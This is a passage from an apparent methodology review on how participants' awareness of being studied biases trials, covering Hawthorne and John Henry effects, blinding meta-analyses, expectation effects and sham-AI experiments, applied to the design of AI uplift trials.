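Laboratory experiments on demand characteristics usually last minutes or hours. Longer studies in factories, schools and clinics involved people who knew for weeks or years that researchers were watching or comparing them. The most famous took place at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric telephone-equipment factory near Chicago that employed roughly 35,000 people in the 1920s.

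### Lighting and rest breaks at the Hawthorne Works

In 1924 the US National Research Council began experiments at the plant to test whether better lighting made workers more productive. It studied three departments of women, most of whom assembled relays (electrical switches) or wound coils of wire. Over about two and a half years, engineers varied the artificial light and recorded output. They made every change on a Monday and told the workers about it. In the main room, the artificial light started at 4 foot-candles, a measure of brightness, and at times reached 36. In the last phase, the engineers moved the workers to a room with blacked-out windows and dimmed the lamps in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, a level they kept for only one day.

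A second study, which had no control group, followed five women who assembled relays in a separate test room. It ran for 270 weeks, from April 1927 to June 1932, and had 24 periods with different working conditions. The researchers added and removed rest breaks, shortened the working day and week, and based the women's pay on the output of their small group instead of the whole plant's. The women could also talk more freely than in the main factory.

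The psychologist John French introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" in 1953. He wrote that production in the test room had risen markedly, and only because of the women's special social position and treatment. Textbooks later taught that output rose with every change, even when the researchers brought back poor lighting and took away the rest breaks. Jones (1992) argues in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* that these accounts got the facts wrong, and that French cited only a book with no statistics beyond simple correlations.

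### What the records show

Jones tested the claim on the weekly records from the relay room. If workers responded to experimental changes as such, any change should have raised their output. For all five regular workers, average output fell slightly in the week of a major change. Jones then adjusted for rest time, illness, faulty materials, heat waves and other influences. The estimated effects of a change were small, some positive and some negative, and the only statistically significant ones in his basic model were negative. He concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect.

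Output in the relay room may have risen for ordinary reasons. In January 1928 the researchers replaced two of the original five women. Those two had averaged about 52 relays an hour, and their successors averaged about 70 and 73 over the following years. Franke and Kaul (1978) attributed most of the variation in output to managerial discipline, the worsening economy and the quality of raw materials. Other scholars dispute whether replacing the two women was disciplinary.

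For decades, historians believed that the lighting data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2011, describe how they found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output jumped just as much on Mondays when the engineers didn't change the light as on Mondays when they did, because it was very low on Saturdays and the plant closed on Sundays.

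The longer trends are also less remarkable than the familiar descriptions of the data, which Levitt and List call "entirely fictional". In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the next round, only the main room had experiments, but output also rose substantially in a room without them. All three rooms then declined again in the summer, which suggests a seasonal pattern rather than a Hawthorne effect.

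Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler Hawthorne effect. After they adjusted for trends and the amount of light, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began. This difference disappeared when they used stricter controls for month-to-month changes in each room. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical variation in artificial light (one standard deviation) changed output by less than 1%.

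Neither reanalysis rules out an overall effect of taking part in the study. Jones acknowledges that moving to the test room and receiving special attention for five years could have raised output throughout. The relay study had one test room and no control group, so it provides only a single observation of any such effect. Most later studies avoid this limitation by comparing people who know they are being studied with people who don't.

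### How much being studied changes behavior

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, searched more than 20 databases for studies designed to measure the effect and found 19. Eight were randomized trials, five used weaker comparison groups, and six compared health workers' behavior with and without observation. All but one of the 19 came from the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind.

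McCambridge and colleagues combined fourteen studies with yes-or-no outcomes. Taking part in a study raised the odds of the outcome by a factor of 1.17 on average (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). In the five randomized trials, the factor was 1.06, and the interval included 1, meaning no effect. The average means little because the results varied so much, and an estimated 93% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

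The table shows several results that McCambridge and colleagues collected. "Less aware" refers to people who did not know about the observation or study, or had not yet filled in its questionnaire. "More aware" refers to people who knew about it or had already filled in the questionnaire.

| People and outcome | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care staff who used hand rub when they should | 29% | 45% |
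| Pediatricians who prescribed antibiotics for viral illness | 46% | 17% |
| Swedes who voted, with an interview after or before the election | 93% | 95% |
| Family doctors who recorded older patients' mental health problems | 19% | 17% |
| Obstetricians who estimated a baby's weight to within 10% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

The largest changes are in things people can do at will, such as cleaning their hands. Estimating a baby's weight takes skill, and the obstetricians were no more accurate when they knew researchers were checking. A randomized trial of 465 reviewers for a medical journal found that knowing about the study did not affect the quality of their reviews. This fits the earlier finding that a request to work harder helps mainly people who have been holding back effort. But a handful of studies is weak evidence for a general rule, and several of them only compared different periods, so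 other things may have changed too.

The pediatricians' case shows that people can react to being studied without guessing the hypothesis. They had agreed to a study of communication and did not know the researchers were interested in prescribing. They may have practiced more carefully in general because a tape recorder was running, although McCambridge and colleagues also think errors in the prescription data probably affected the result.

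McCambridge and colleagues conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect". Filling in a questionnaire can make someone think about a cancer test for the first time, and a researcher in the room can make a doctor want to look conscientious. There is no reason to expect these two influences to be equally large. They recommend that researchers define the term whenever they use it. In *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) propose that title as a broader name for all such influences.

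Both arms of an AI uplift trial know that they are in a study, so the average effect of 1.17 would mostly cancel out if it were similar in both. In the earlier example, 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% with it. If being studied multiplied the odds of success by 1.17 in both arms, the rates would become 11.5% and 22.6%, and their ratio would fall only from 2 to 1.97. If it affected the control arm alone, the ratio would fall to 1.74. Studies that compare aware with unaware people don't measure how much the reactions of two aware groups differ.

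### Special attention in school experiments

Education researchers worried early on that pupils in a new program might improve only because of the attention. Many added a "Hawthorne control" group, which received some extra attention or activity but not the program. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) collected 86 experiments that used such groups. Some researchers gave the controls extra contact with the experimenter, others told them they were in an experiment, and the largest number gave them a substitute activity that took similar time and effort.

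Adair and colleagues could compare these specially treated controls with ordinary controls, who received nothing, in 38 experiments. The specially treated controls scored 0.01 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.08). The programs raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations, so the method could detect a modest effect. None of the three procedures made a detectable difference. In the eight experiments that tested awareness of being in an experiment, the estimate was 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.19).

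If attention produced part of a program's benefit, the specially treated controls should have scored between the other two groups. Only three of the 38 experiments clearly showed this pattern along with a significant program effect. In 25, no two groups differed significantly, so many of the individual experiments were probably too small to be informative.

These results are reassuring about the effects of attention, but less so about the effects of beliefs. They concern learning, which is closer to an uplift trial's outcomes than hand washing is. But most of the experiments studied children, who may care less than adults about what a researcher hopes to find, and the substitute activities gave pupils little reason to expect an improvement. Adair and colleagues thought that expectations about the treatment, or guesses about the hypothesis, were more likely sources of bias than attention.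 They noted that an earlier review of research on psychotherapy, where patients do expect to improve, had found an average placebo effect of 0.56 standard deviations.

One small trial in the review by McCambridge and colleagues came closer to testing such expectations. Researchers led twenty adolescent dental patients to believe they were in the experimental arm of a trial, while twenty others received their usual care and knew nothing about a study. After three months the first group had an average plaque score of 54, against 78 for the second, and the gap was still there at six months. The comparison cannot separate the effect of believing in a treatment from the effects of taking part in research.

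### The case for the John Henry effect

Adair and colleagues looked at control groups that received something extra, whereas participants in the control arm of an uplift trial know that they are missing something. The classic example of such a group also comes from education. In the 1970–71 school year, the US Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a federal anti-poverty agency, paid six private companies to teach reading and mathematics to low-achieving pupils in 18 school districts. Under this arrangement, called performance contracting, the companies' pay depended on how much their pupils improved. Other schools in the same districts kept their own teachers and served as controls. The experiment included about 27,000 pupils and cost about $6 million.

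The companies did no better than the ordinary schools. In the grades where OEO could compare average gains, the two groups never differed by more than 0.2 of a grade level. In 1972 the education researcher Gary Saretsky proposed that the control teachers had worked unusually hard because they feared the companies would replace them. He named this the John Henry effect, after the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died of exhaustion.

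The World Bank economist David McKenzie reviews Saretsky's evidence in *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?* Mathematics scores in the control schools were considerably higher in the year of the experiment than in the two years before, and project directors described control teachers as "out to show that they could do a better job than those outsiders".

The rise in the control schools' scores is the more important evidence because it compares those schools with their own past, so a drop in the companies' performance could not have caused it. But McKenzie points out that other reforms or a more able group of pupils could have. The interviews with the directors support Saretsky's account of the teachers' motives, although the directors were describing other people and by then may have been looking for a reason why the project had failed.

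The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the experiment in 1973 in *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*. It found many faults that make Saretsky's explanation hard to test. OEO had given the companies the weakest schools, so the control pupils were ahead before the experiment began. The control pupils scored higher in 119 of 212 comparisons of initial tests, and the companies' pupils scored higher in 18. GAO noted that pupils who start at different levels tend to improve at different rates, and that no statistical adjustment could reliably remove the resulting bias.

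In nine of the ten districts for which GAO reports class times, control classes in grades 1 to 3 also spent longer on reading than the companies' classes did, and in some districts they spent more than twice as long. There was no such pattern in mathematics. The companies also had to start in a hurry, with newly hired staff and missing materials. Any of these problems could have hidden a real advantage of the companies' methods, even if the control teachers made no extra effort.

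GAO also found possible reasons why the control schools improved on their own earlier scores. OEO monitored the companies for teaching to the test but did not monitor the control schools. At least one control school had a special program for weak pupils. If control teachers drilled pupils for the tests because they felt threatened, that would be rivalry, but it would not mean that the pupils had learned more. OEO saw signs of both unusually small and unusually large gains among the control groups, which looks more like noisy measurement than a general effort to beat the contractors.

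Still, teachers probably did want to compete. GAO found that school staff in several districts were openly hostile to the companies. But the episode can't be used to estimate how much the competition raised scores.

In *The John Henry Effect*, Saretsky (1975) later described four evaluations in which he believed the effect had occurred. He expected it when people in a control group saw an innovation as a threat to their jobs, pay, status or usual way of working.

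### When to expect rivalry and when demoralization

Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell's 1979 textbook on field experiments made compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralization standard terms. Its successor, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), says that rivalry can arise when the assignment to groups is public. The control group then has someone to compete with, and it has more reason to compete if the other group's success would harm it, as in Saretsky's example.

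Demoralization can arise when people receive no treatment or one they consider worse. In the book's main example, a program offered unemployed high school dropouts a diploma and help choosing a career. Its designers assigned only a quarter of the applicants to the control group, but many in that group were profoundly demoralized. They had little confidence in their abilities and had needed courage to apply for what may have been their last chance.

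Both reactions arise when participants compare what they received with what they might have received, so Shadish and colleagues expect them in any study that allows this comparison, with or without random assignment. Reactions can also vary, and the book cites a study in which people who were denied a treatment reported a variety of feelings about it. Even the favored group can become demoralized if its hopes rise and then fall, as happened in a trial for homeless people with drug problems. The better-served group expected improved services, then lost some of them to funding cuts and local opposition to housing.

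Staff can react as well. In the same trial, service providers complained that the two groups' care was unequal, and they gave the control group some of the enhanced services. Shadish and colleagues call this compensatory equalization. In an uplift trial, a supervisor who felt sorry for participants without AI might give them extra hints, which would make the estimated uplift too low.

Shadish and colleagues regard all of these as problems in describing the treatment. The trial still measures an effect, but an accurate description of the treatment has to include the participants' reactions.

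### Attempts to measure a control group's reaction

To measure how control participants react to being in a trial, researchers need to compare them with similar people who receive the same care but don't know about the trial. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 86 school experiments that Adair and colleagues collected, only three added a second control group for a purpose like this.

A study of tuberculosis patients in the review by McCambridge and colleagues did make this comparison. It followed 46 patients in the control arm of a clinical trial and 85 others who received the same usual care outside the trial because they came to the clinic after it had filled its monthly quota. After six months, 30% of the trial's control patients were still in treatment, compared with 21% of the other patients. After a year, the figures were 20% and 19%. The control patients showed no sign of giving up,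 and may have tried harder for a while. But the trial included only people who had agreed to take part, and they may already have been more cooperative. With so few patients, the difference at six months could also be due to chance.

Evidence of demoralization is weaker. McKenzie discusses two American programs that economists have cited as examples. In one, for homeless drug users in Alabama, cocaine relapse in the control group rose by 11% during the experiment. In the other, in Baltimore, some young unemployed people who were not selected for tutoring and job-search training reportedly became discouraged and stayed on welfare longer. Both results could have other causes. Homeless drug users may relapse more over time whether or not they are disappointed, and people without job training may stay on welfare longer because they lack the training.

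McKenzie could not think of a convincing example from trials in developing countries and suspects that these effects are mostly unimportant. He argues that people apply for many jobs, loans and programs, so missing out on one may disappoint them only briefly. He makes an exception for large, life-changing programs and for poor villages where nothing else is available. He also admits that researchers may have found little evidence of these effects because they have rarely looked.

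Researchers invoke the Hawthorne effect much more readily than they measure it. McCambridge and colleagues believe the term is most often used to explain an unexpected result after the fact, especially a disappointing one. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. They had tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data indicated a decline, and they wondered whether the trial itself was responsible. The shared rise against the general trend makes this suspicion reasonable, but the trial's own data could not confirm it because no group was unaware of the trial.

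The same caution applies to uplift trials. Without a measurement, rivalry or demoralization can explain away almost any unwelcome result.

### One-day and eight-week AI trials

The length of a trial probably affects these reactions, but the evidence doesn't establish how. In the review by McCambridge and colleagues, patients' ratings of care from Tanzanian clinicians rose by 13% when researchers began to watch, then returned to their earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. A one-day AI trial could end before such an effect fades, while an eight-week trial would mostly take place afterward. But the adolescents' teeth stayed cleaner for six months, so the reaction may not fade even in a long trial.

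McKenzie's argument about momentary disappointment applies less well to AI trials than to the programs he has in mind. Those programs try to change incomes or employment, which researchers measure months later and which depend on much more than a participant's mood on the day of the lottery. In an uplift trial, the outcome is the participant's work during the study, so even a few hours of disappointment could affect all the work in a one-day trial. Over eight weeks, the initial disappointment has time to pass, but repeated failure at a difficult task could renew it, particularly if the participant believes that AI would have helped.

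Rivalry seems unlikely to be strong among novices in a laboratory. Their jobs do not depend on whether a chatbot can teach biology, and in the Active Site trial the two arms worked in separate rooms, so they had few chances to compare progress. Professional programmers or scientists are more like Saretsky's teachers, because a finding that AI greatly improves performance might threaten their income or standing. If rivalry matters at all in uplift research, it is most likely to matter in trials with experts, although experts who already depend on AI might instead resent having to work without it.

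Researchers can also examine experts' reactions more easily than novices'. Programmers have records of earlier work, so researchers could compare control participants with their own past performance, as Saretsky did with schools. The comparison would be more convincing if it included similar programmers outside the trial, whose records would show whether tasks or tools had changed since then. A novice who has never worked in a laboratory has no such record, so a trial of novices would need another way to estimate how they would have performed if they had not known about the AI arm.

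## Trials that compare blinded with unblinded participants

Researchers can measure how knowing one's group affects a result by running the same comparison twice, once with blinded participants and once with participants who know what they received. In the earlier model, the difference between the two results is the bias from the arms' reactions. Nobody can run this pair of trials with a chatbot, but medical researchers have done so with needles and capsules, and economists with seeds. Psychologists can't hide mental training from the people doing it, so they have varied what participants expect from it.

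### Treatments tested both ways

Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, searched for trials that randomized patients to a blinded or an open version of the same study, and found 12, with 3,869 patients. Two of the trials had four groups, a treatment group and a control group in each version. One tested echinacea capsules for colds, and the other tested "distant healing" for chronic fatigue.

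The remaining ten trials tested acupuncture and had only three groups: real acupuncture, sham acupuncture (for example, shallow needling away from the traditional points) and no acupuncture. The researchers told patients that the trial compared two kinds of acupuncture with no treatment. Patients who got needles therefore did not know that one kind was a sham, while patients who got none knew they had missed out. This gives both comparisons:

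open estimate = real acupuncture − no acupuncture

blinded estimate = real acupuncture − sham acupuncture

bias = open estimate − blinded estimate = sham acupuncture − no acupuncture.

When patients rated their own symptoms, the unblinded comparisons across all 12 trials overstated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71). A bias of that size would make a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations look more than twice as large. The average overstatement was 0.63 in the acupuncture trials and 0.17 in the other two, where the confidence interval included zero.

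The acupuncture figure probably overstates the effect of participants knowing which group they are in. It is the difference between sham needling and no needling, so it includes any other effects of the sham sessions, such as those of repeated contact with an attentive practitioner or of the shallow needles themselves. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also suspect that acupuncture's needles, close contact and ancient theory give patients unusually high hopes.

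Patients can rate their pain differently without feeling any different, so this bias might not extend to outcomes that someone else measures. In an acupuncture trial of 560 osteoarthritis patients, blinded staff timed how quickly the patients could stand up and walk. Lack of patient blinding made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.22). Four other trials with blinded observers also showed no sign of bias, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues caution that it would take many more trials to rule out a moderate bias. Of these outcomes, the walking test is the most similar to an uplift trial's because it measures performance, but it lasts only seconds, so a discouraged person has little time to give up.

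Knowing their group did change how control patients behaved over longer periods. In the ten trials that lasted more than two weeks, about 7% of control patients dropped out when they knew their group, compared with 4% when they did not (risk ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.70). Unblinded control patients also seemed more likely to use other treatments, such as rescue medication, though the evidence for this was weaker. In an AI uplift trial, the equivalent behaviors would be control participants giving up or secretly using a chatbot.

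### The MetaBLIND study

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, looked for the same bias in a much larger body of evidence and did not find it. Their study, MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of trials on the same question) covering 1,153 trials in all. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials. The researchers divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded trials. Lower odds ratios meant more benefit, so a result below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit.

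The result for blinding patients was 0.91 when patients reported their own outcomes (95% credible interval 0.61 to 1.34) and 0.98 when blinded observers reported them (0.69 to 1.39). Blinding doctors or outcome assessors made no clear difference on average either. Even when assessors had to use a lot of judgment, such as when rating depression, unblinded trials did not show larger benefits. The researchers wrote that they had not expected this.

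The usual way to put the two studies on one scale is to multiply the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π (about 0.55), which gives an approximate difference in standard deviations. In the table, positive numbers mean that the open trials overstated the benefit.

| Study and outcome | Bias from not blinding patients, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, patients' own reports (12 trials) | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
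| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, timed walking test (1 trial) | 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.22 |
| MetaBLIND, patients' own reports (132 trials) | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.27 |
| MetaBLIND, blinded observers (95 trials) | 0.01 | −0.18 to 0.20 |

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' intervals for patient-reported outcomes do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Differences in the treatments tested may explain much of it. All 12 trials in the first study tested alternative medicine, but only 5 of the 132 MetaBLIND trials with patient-reported outcomes did. The average of 0.17 for echinacea and distant healing is well within MetaBLIND's interval.

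Hróbjartsson and colleagues also examined 12 trials in which patients knew they might receive a placebo. These trials had no open treatment group, so they probably understate the bias. In the four that tested standard medical treatments, the estimated bias was 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.44). A bias of about 0.2 standard deviations in patients' reports of ordinary treatments is therefore compatible with both studies.

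Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials that could differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, trials designed to resemble everyday practice may be less likely to blind patients and may also find smaller benefits because patients follow the treatment less strictly. This could hide an exaggeration caused by lack of blinding. Patients in supposedly blinded trials may also have worked out what they were taking. When Moustgaard and colleagues excluded trials whose blinding status was unclear, the ratio for patient-reported outcomes moved from 0.91 to 1.10, reversing the direction of the estimated bias. They recommend that researchers keep blinding patients where they can.

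Other comparisons between trials have mostly found small differences. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* reports that effects were 0.12 standard deviations larger in dental trials without adequate patient blinding (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.23). *The impact of blinding on trial results* combines seven studies of blinding patients and healthcare providers and gives a ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.77 to 1.05). It rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

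The evidence that lack of blinding biases objective outcomes less than patients' reports is thin and comes mainly from comparisons within trials. MetaBLIND's estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials without blinded participants, whether the outcomes were objective or subjective. Differences in reporting alone should have affected mainly the subjective outcomes, so either participants' behavior changed or the open trials differed from the blinded ones in some other way.

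### Cowpeas in Tanzania

A farming experiment is the clearest case of an objective outcome that depended on what people knew. *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers gave Tanzanian farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seed. They ran two trials in Morogoro, according to the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. Farmers in the open trial knew which seed they had, while in the double-blind trial neither the farmers nor the staff who dealt with them knew.

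In the open trial, modern seed outperformed traditional seed only because farmers reacted to knowing which seed they had. Farmers who knew they had modern seed harvested as much as farmers who did not know which seed they had, while farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested much less. In the model's terms, the seed's own effect and the treated arm's reaction were both about zero, so the whole estimate came from the control arm's reaction.

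A farmer who believes her seed is ordinary may sensibly save her best land and her weeding time for another crop. This would look like demoralization even if she resented no one.

It is also unclear which farmers behaved unusually. Those in the double-blind trial knew they might have modern seed and may therefore have taken more care than usual. The farmers who knew they had traditional seed may have farmed as they did every year.

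A farmer who knows she has bought modern seed may tend it more carefully, and the larger harvest is then a real consequence of adopting the seed. But her extra labor and land have a cost, and the open trial's estimate of the seed's effect would include everything they produced. The same problem arises in an AI trial if participants with a chatbot work longer because they think the task has become feasible. Their additional success is real, but they might have achieved some of it by working longer without the chatbot.

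Bulte and colleagues add that standard measures of farmers' behavior missed most of the reaction, which they inferred from the harvests. The trial covered one crop in one part of one country, so it cannot establish how large such reactions usually are, but it shows that they can produce an apparent benefit where the treatment has none.

### Expectations in mental training

Trials of memory and reasoning training have the same problem as AI trials, because participants know what they are practicing. Many researchers use an active control, meaning that the control group does a substitute activity, as in the school experiments. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that this is not enough, because an active control equalizes time and attention but participants still form beliefs about what their own activity should improve. For example,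 people who play a fast shooting game may expect to do better on a test of quick vision, while people who play a slow puzzle game may not. If the shooting-game group then improves more on that test, either the game or the expectation could be responsible.

Boot and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure what each group expects on each test, and that a comparison is fair only if the groups' expectations are equal. Internet access is a useful active control in an uplift trial in that it gives participants something to work with, but people with a search engine and people with a chatbot may not expect to do equally well.

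Cyrus Foroughi of George Mason University and colleagues tried to create such an expectation. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that they recruited 50 people with two flyers. One advertised a study of "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" and claimed that "numerous studies have shown that working memory training can increase fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The other only offered credits for taking part in an unspecified study.

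Participants took two reasoning tests, trained for one hour, and took two more tests the next day. The staff did not know which flyer each person had answered. According to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Placebo effects in brain training* (2016), people who had answered the flyer that promised a benefit improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not improve. An hour of practice is very unlikely to raise intelligence that much.

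The participants chose which flyer to answer, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The ACSH, an American science advocacy group, noted that those who came for brain training were more likely to believe that intelligence can change. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* considers and rejects the possibility that this belief confounded the result. But people who came only for credits may also have cared less about the second day's tests.

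Selection of this kind can also complicate medical comparisons. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* describes an Estonian study of hormone therapy that assigned women to a blinded or an open trial before they agreed to join. Different kinds of women joined each trial, which could explain why the results differed.

### Randomly assigned expectations

In *Expectation effects in working memory training*, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) removed the self-selection by assigning expectations at random. They told some participants that training would improve their test performance and others that it would worsen it. Within each group, half practiced a demanding memory task and half played a trivia game, for twenty 20-minute sessions. Halfway through, everyone took a test that was secretly easier for people with positive expectations and harder for the rest,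 so that their experience would seem to confirm what they had been told.

Participants with positive expectations did better on the final tests, whichever training they had received. Expectation raised scores about as much after the memory training as after the trivia game, though a sample of 125 may be too small to detect a difference. If the same is true in AI uplift trials, raising both arms' expectations equally would not change the difference between their results.

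The evidence for the effect is not strong. The p-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and would have been above 0.05 in a two-sided test. They also excluded many participants who had not followed the instructions or had incomplete data. The effect disappeared after they explained the deception and retested people a week later, but the week without training could also explain this.

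More recent studies have found no effect. Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) showed 140 people a short video before they played a virtual reality shooting game for ten minutes. For some, the video promised that such games sharpen attention. Among participants who had already taken the attention test, the promise raised stated expectations but not scores. The data were about five times as likely if expectation had no effect on improvement as if it had one. An earlier experiment by Tiraboschi and colleagues had found an improvement on the same kind of test after a written promise and a game of Sudoku. Joessel and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce that result with more participants and better blinding.

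The failed replications and the experiment by Parong and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Gonçalves and colleagues asked people to spot a shape that flashed on a screen for 21 milliseconds. Parong and colleagues included a similar test and found no expectation effect on it either. They did find effects on reasoning puzzles, a memory task and a task that required switching between rules. Persistence probably helps more with solving a puzzle than with spotting a shape shown so briefly. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from exploratory analyses and the same study found no clear effect on some other demanding tests.

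Gonçalves and colleagues asked participants about their expectations only at the end, when participants' own results could have shaped their answers. Asking participants afterwards to guess the hypothesis has the same weakness. Among participants who had not taken the first test, and so had nothing to compare their performance with, the video did not raise stated expectations.

### Objective outcomes that depend on effort

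Objective tests and blinded graders prevent participants in an AI uplift trial from improving their results just by reporting them more favorably, so the 0.56 standard deviations from the medical trials is a poor guess for the bias in an uplift trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues doubt that any uniform correction would work even in medicine.

But a cowpea harvest is an objective measure too, and its weight still depends on months of decisions by a farmer who knew which seed she had. A laboratory protocol or a piece of software similarly reflects how long a participant searched for an answer, whether she repeated a failed step and how carefully she checked her work. Blinding the graders doesn't prevent participants' knowledge of their own assignment from affecting that effort.

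Trials that give participants more time and more choices should therefore be more vulnerable. In this respect, an eight-week laboratory trial is more like the farmers' growing season than the timed walk. But the farmers could not learn how good their seed was until the plants grew, whereas a chatbot user starts finding out within minutes whether the chatbot helps. That experience may correct a false belief about the AI, but control participants have no such chance to correct their beliefs about what they are missing.

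Dropout is unlikely to distort an uplift estimate much if it is as modest as in the acupuncture trials. For example, if 10% of control participants would succeed, and knowing their group makes an extra 3% of the arm leave, the success rate falls only to 9.7%. This assumes that researchers count those who leave as failures, and that they were as likely to succeed as anyone else. Reduced effort among the people who stay could matter far more, and it is harder to detect. Attendance records and search logs can show that a control participant came every day and kept looking things up, but may not show that she had stopped checking her measurements.

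## Experiments with sham AI

In a sham AI experiment, researchers tell participants that an AI is assisting them when nothing is. If participants perform differently when they think the AI is on, the difference must come from that belief or from chance. An open trial cannot separate the effect of believing one has AI assistance from the effect of having it.

In the earlier notation, such an experiment estimates

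sham effect = E[Y(0, AI)] − E[Y(0, C)].

Suppose that believing one is using AI changes performance by the same amount whether or not the AI is real. The AI arm's reaction in an open trial would then equal E[Y(0, AI)] − E[Y(0, N)]. Subtracting the control arm's reaction, E[Y(0, C)] − E[Y(0, N)], leaves the sham effect, E[Y(0, AI)] − E[Y(0, C)]. A sham experiment would therefore measure the whole bias of an open trial on the same task.

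### Tasks and cover stories

People would recognize a fake chatbot from its first reply, so researchers have used sham AI that supposedly works in the background. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each of a series of words. In the first experiment, they told one group that the system would make the puzzles easier after errors and harder after correct answers. They told a second group that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and emotions through the webcam, and a third that nothing would adjust it. Everyone got the same 20 words in random order. In the second experiment, each person solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 369 people for the first experiment and 100 for the second but analyzed only 255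 and 75, mainly because many of the others had misunderstood the instructions.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used a simpler task. A letter flashed on a screen for 50 milliseconds, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with a sham AI that was "active" and 200 times with it "inactive". The AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. About half of the 64 people in the analysis read that the system was cutting-edge and improved performance. The rest read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

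In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) used an ordinary office mouse as the sham. Their 28 participants, all students, clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Each did one round with no claimed support, one with "predictive AI" said to smooth and speed up the cursor, and one with a biosensor said to let AI adapt the cursor to their body's signals. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the story believable.

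The table compares what people expected with what they achieved. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, is the difficulty of a movement in bits divided by the time it takes.

| Experiment and sham | Expected without AI | Expected with sham AI | Result without AI | Result with sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment, error-based system | – | Higher than without | 70.6% solved | 71.1% solved |
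| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment, webcam AI | – | No clear difference | 70.6% solved | 67.6% solved |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment, webcam AI | 21 of 40 puzzles | 24 of 40 puzzles | 60.8% solved | 61.2% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues, pace-setting AI | 130 of 200 letters | 142 of 200 letters | 89.4% correct, 611 ms | 90.1% correct, 604 ms |
| von Felten and colleagues, predictive AI | 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 5.6 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.57 bits per second |
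| von Felten and colleagues, biosensor AI | 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 5.6 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.60 bits per second |

The expected scores from Kloft and colleagues average the estimates that participants gave before and after the task.

### Expectations and self-ratings

In every comparison but one, people expected to do better with the sham AI. The exception was the webcam AI in the first puzzle experiment, though the same cover story did raise expectations in the second, where each participant tried both conditions.

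Participants often still held these beliefs after the task. People who had heard about the error-based system rated their own performance higher than the control group did, although they had solved about as many puzzles. With the mouse, standard questionnaires on workload and usability and a question about the participant's own performance showed no clear differences between the conditions. But in interviews, most participants reported noticing the AI's support, and several described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster. Nobody suspected a deception, even when the interviewer asked directly. An uplift trial that relied on participants' own accounts of how much the AI helped could therefore produce badly wrong results.

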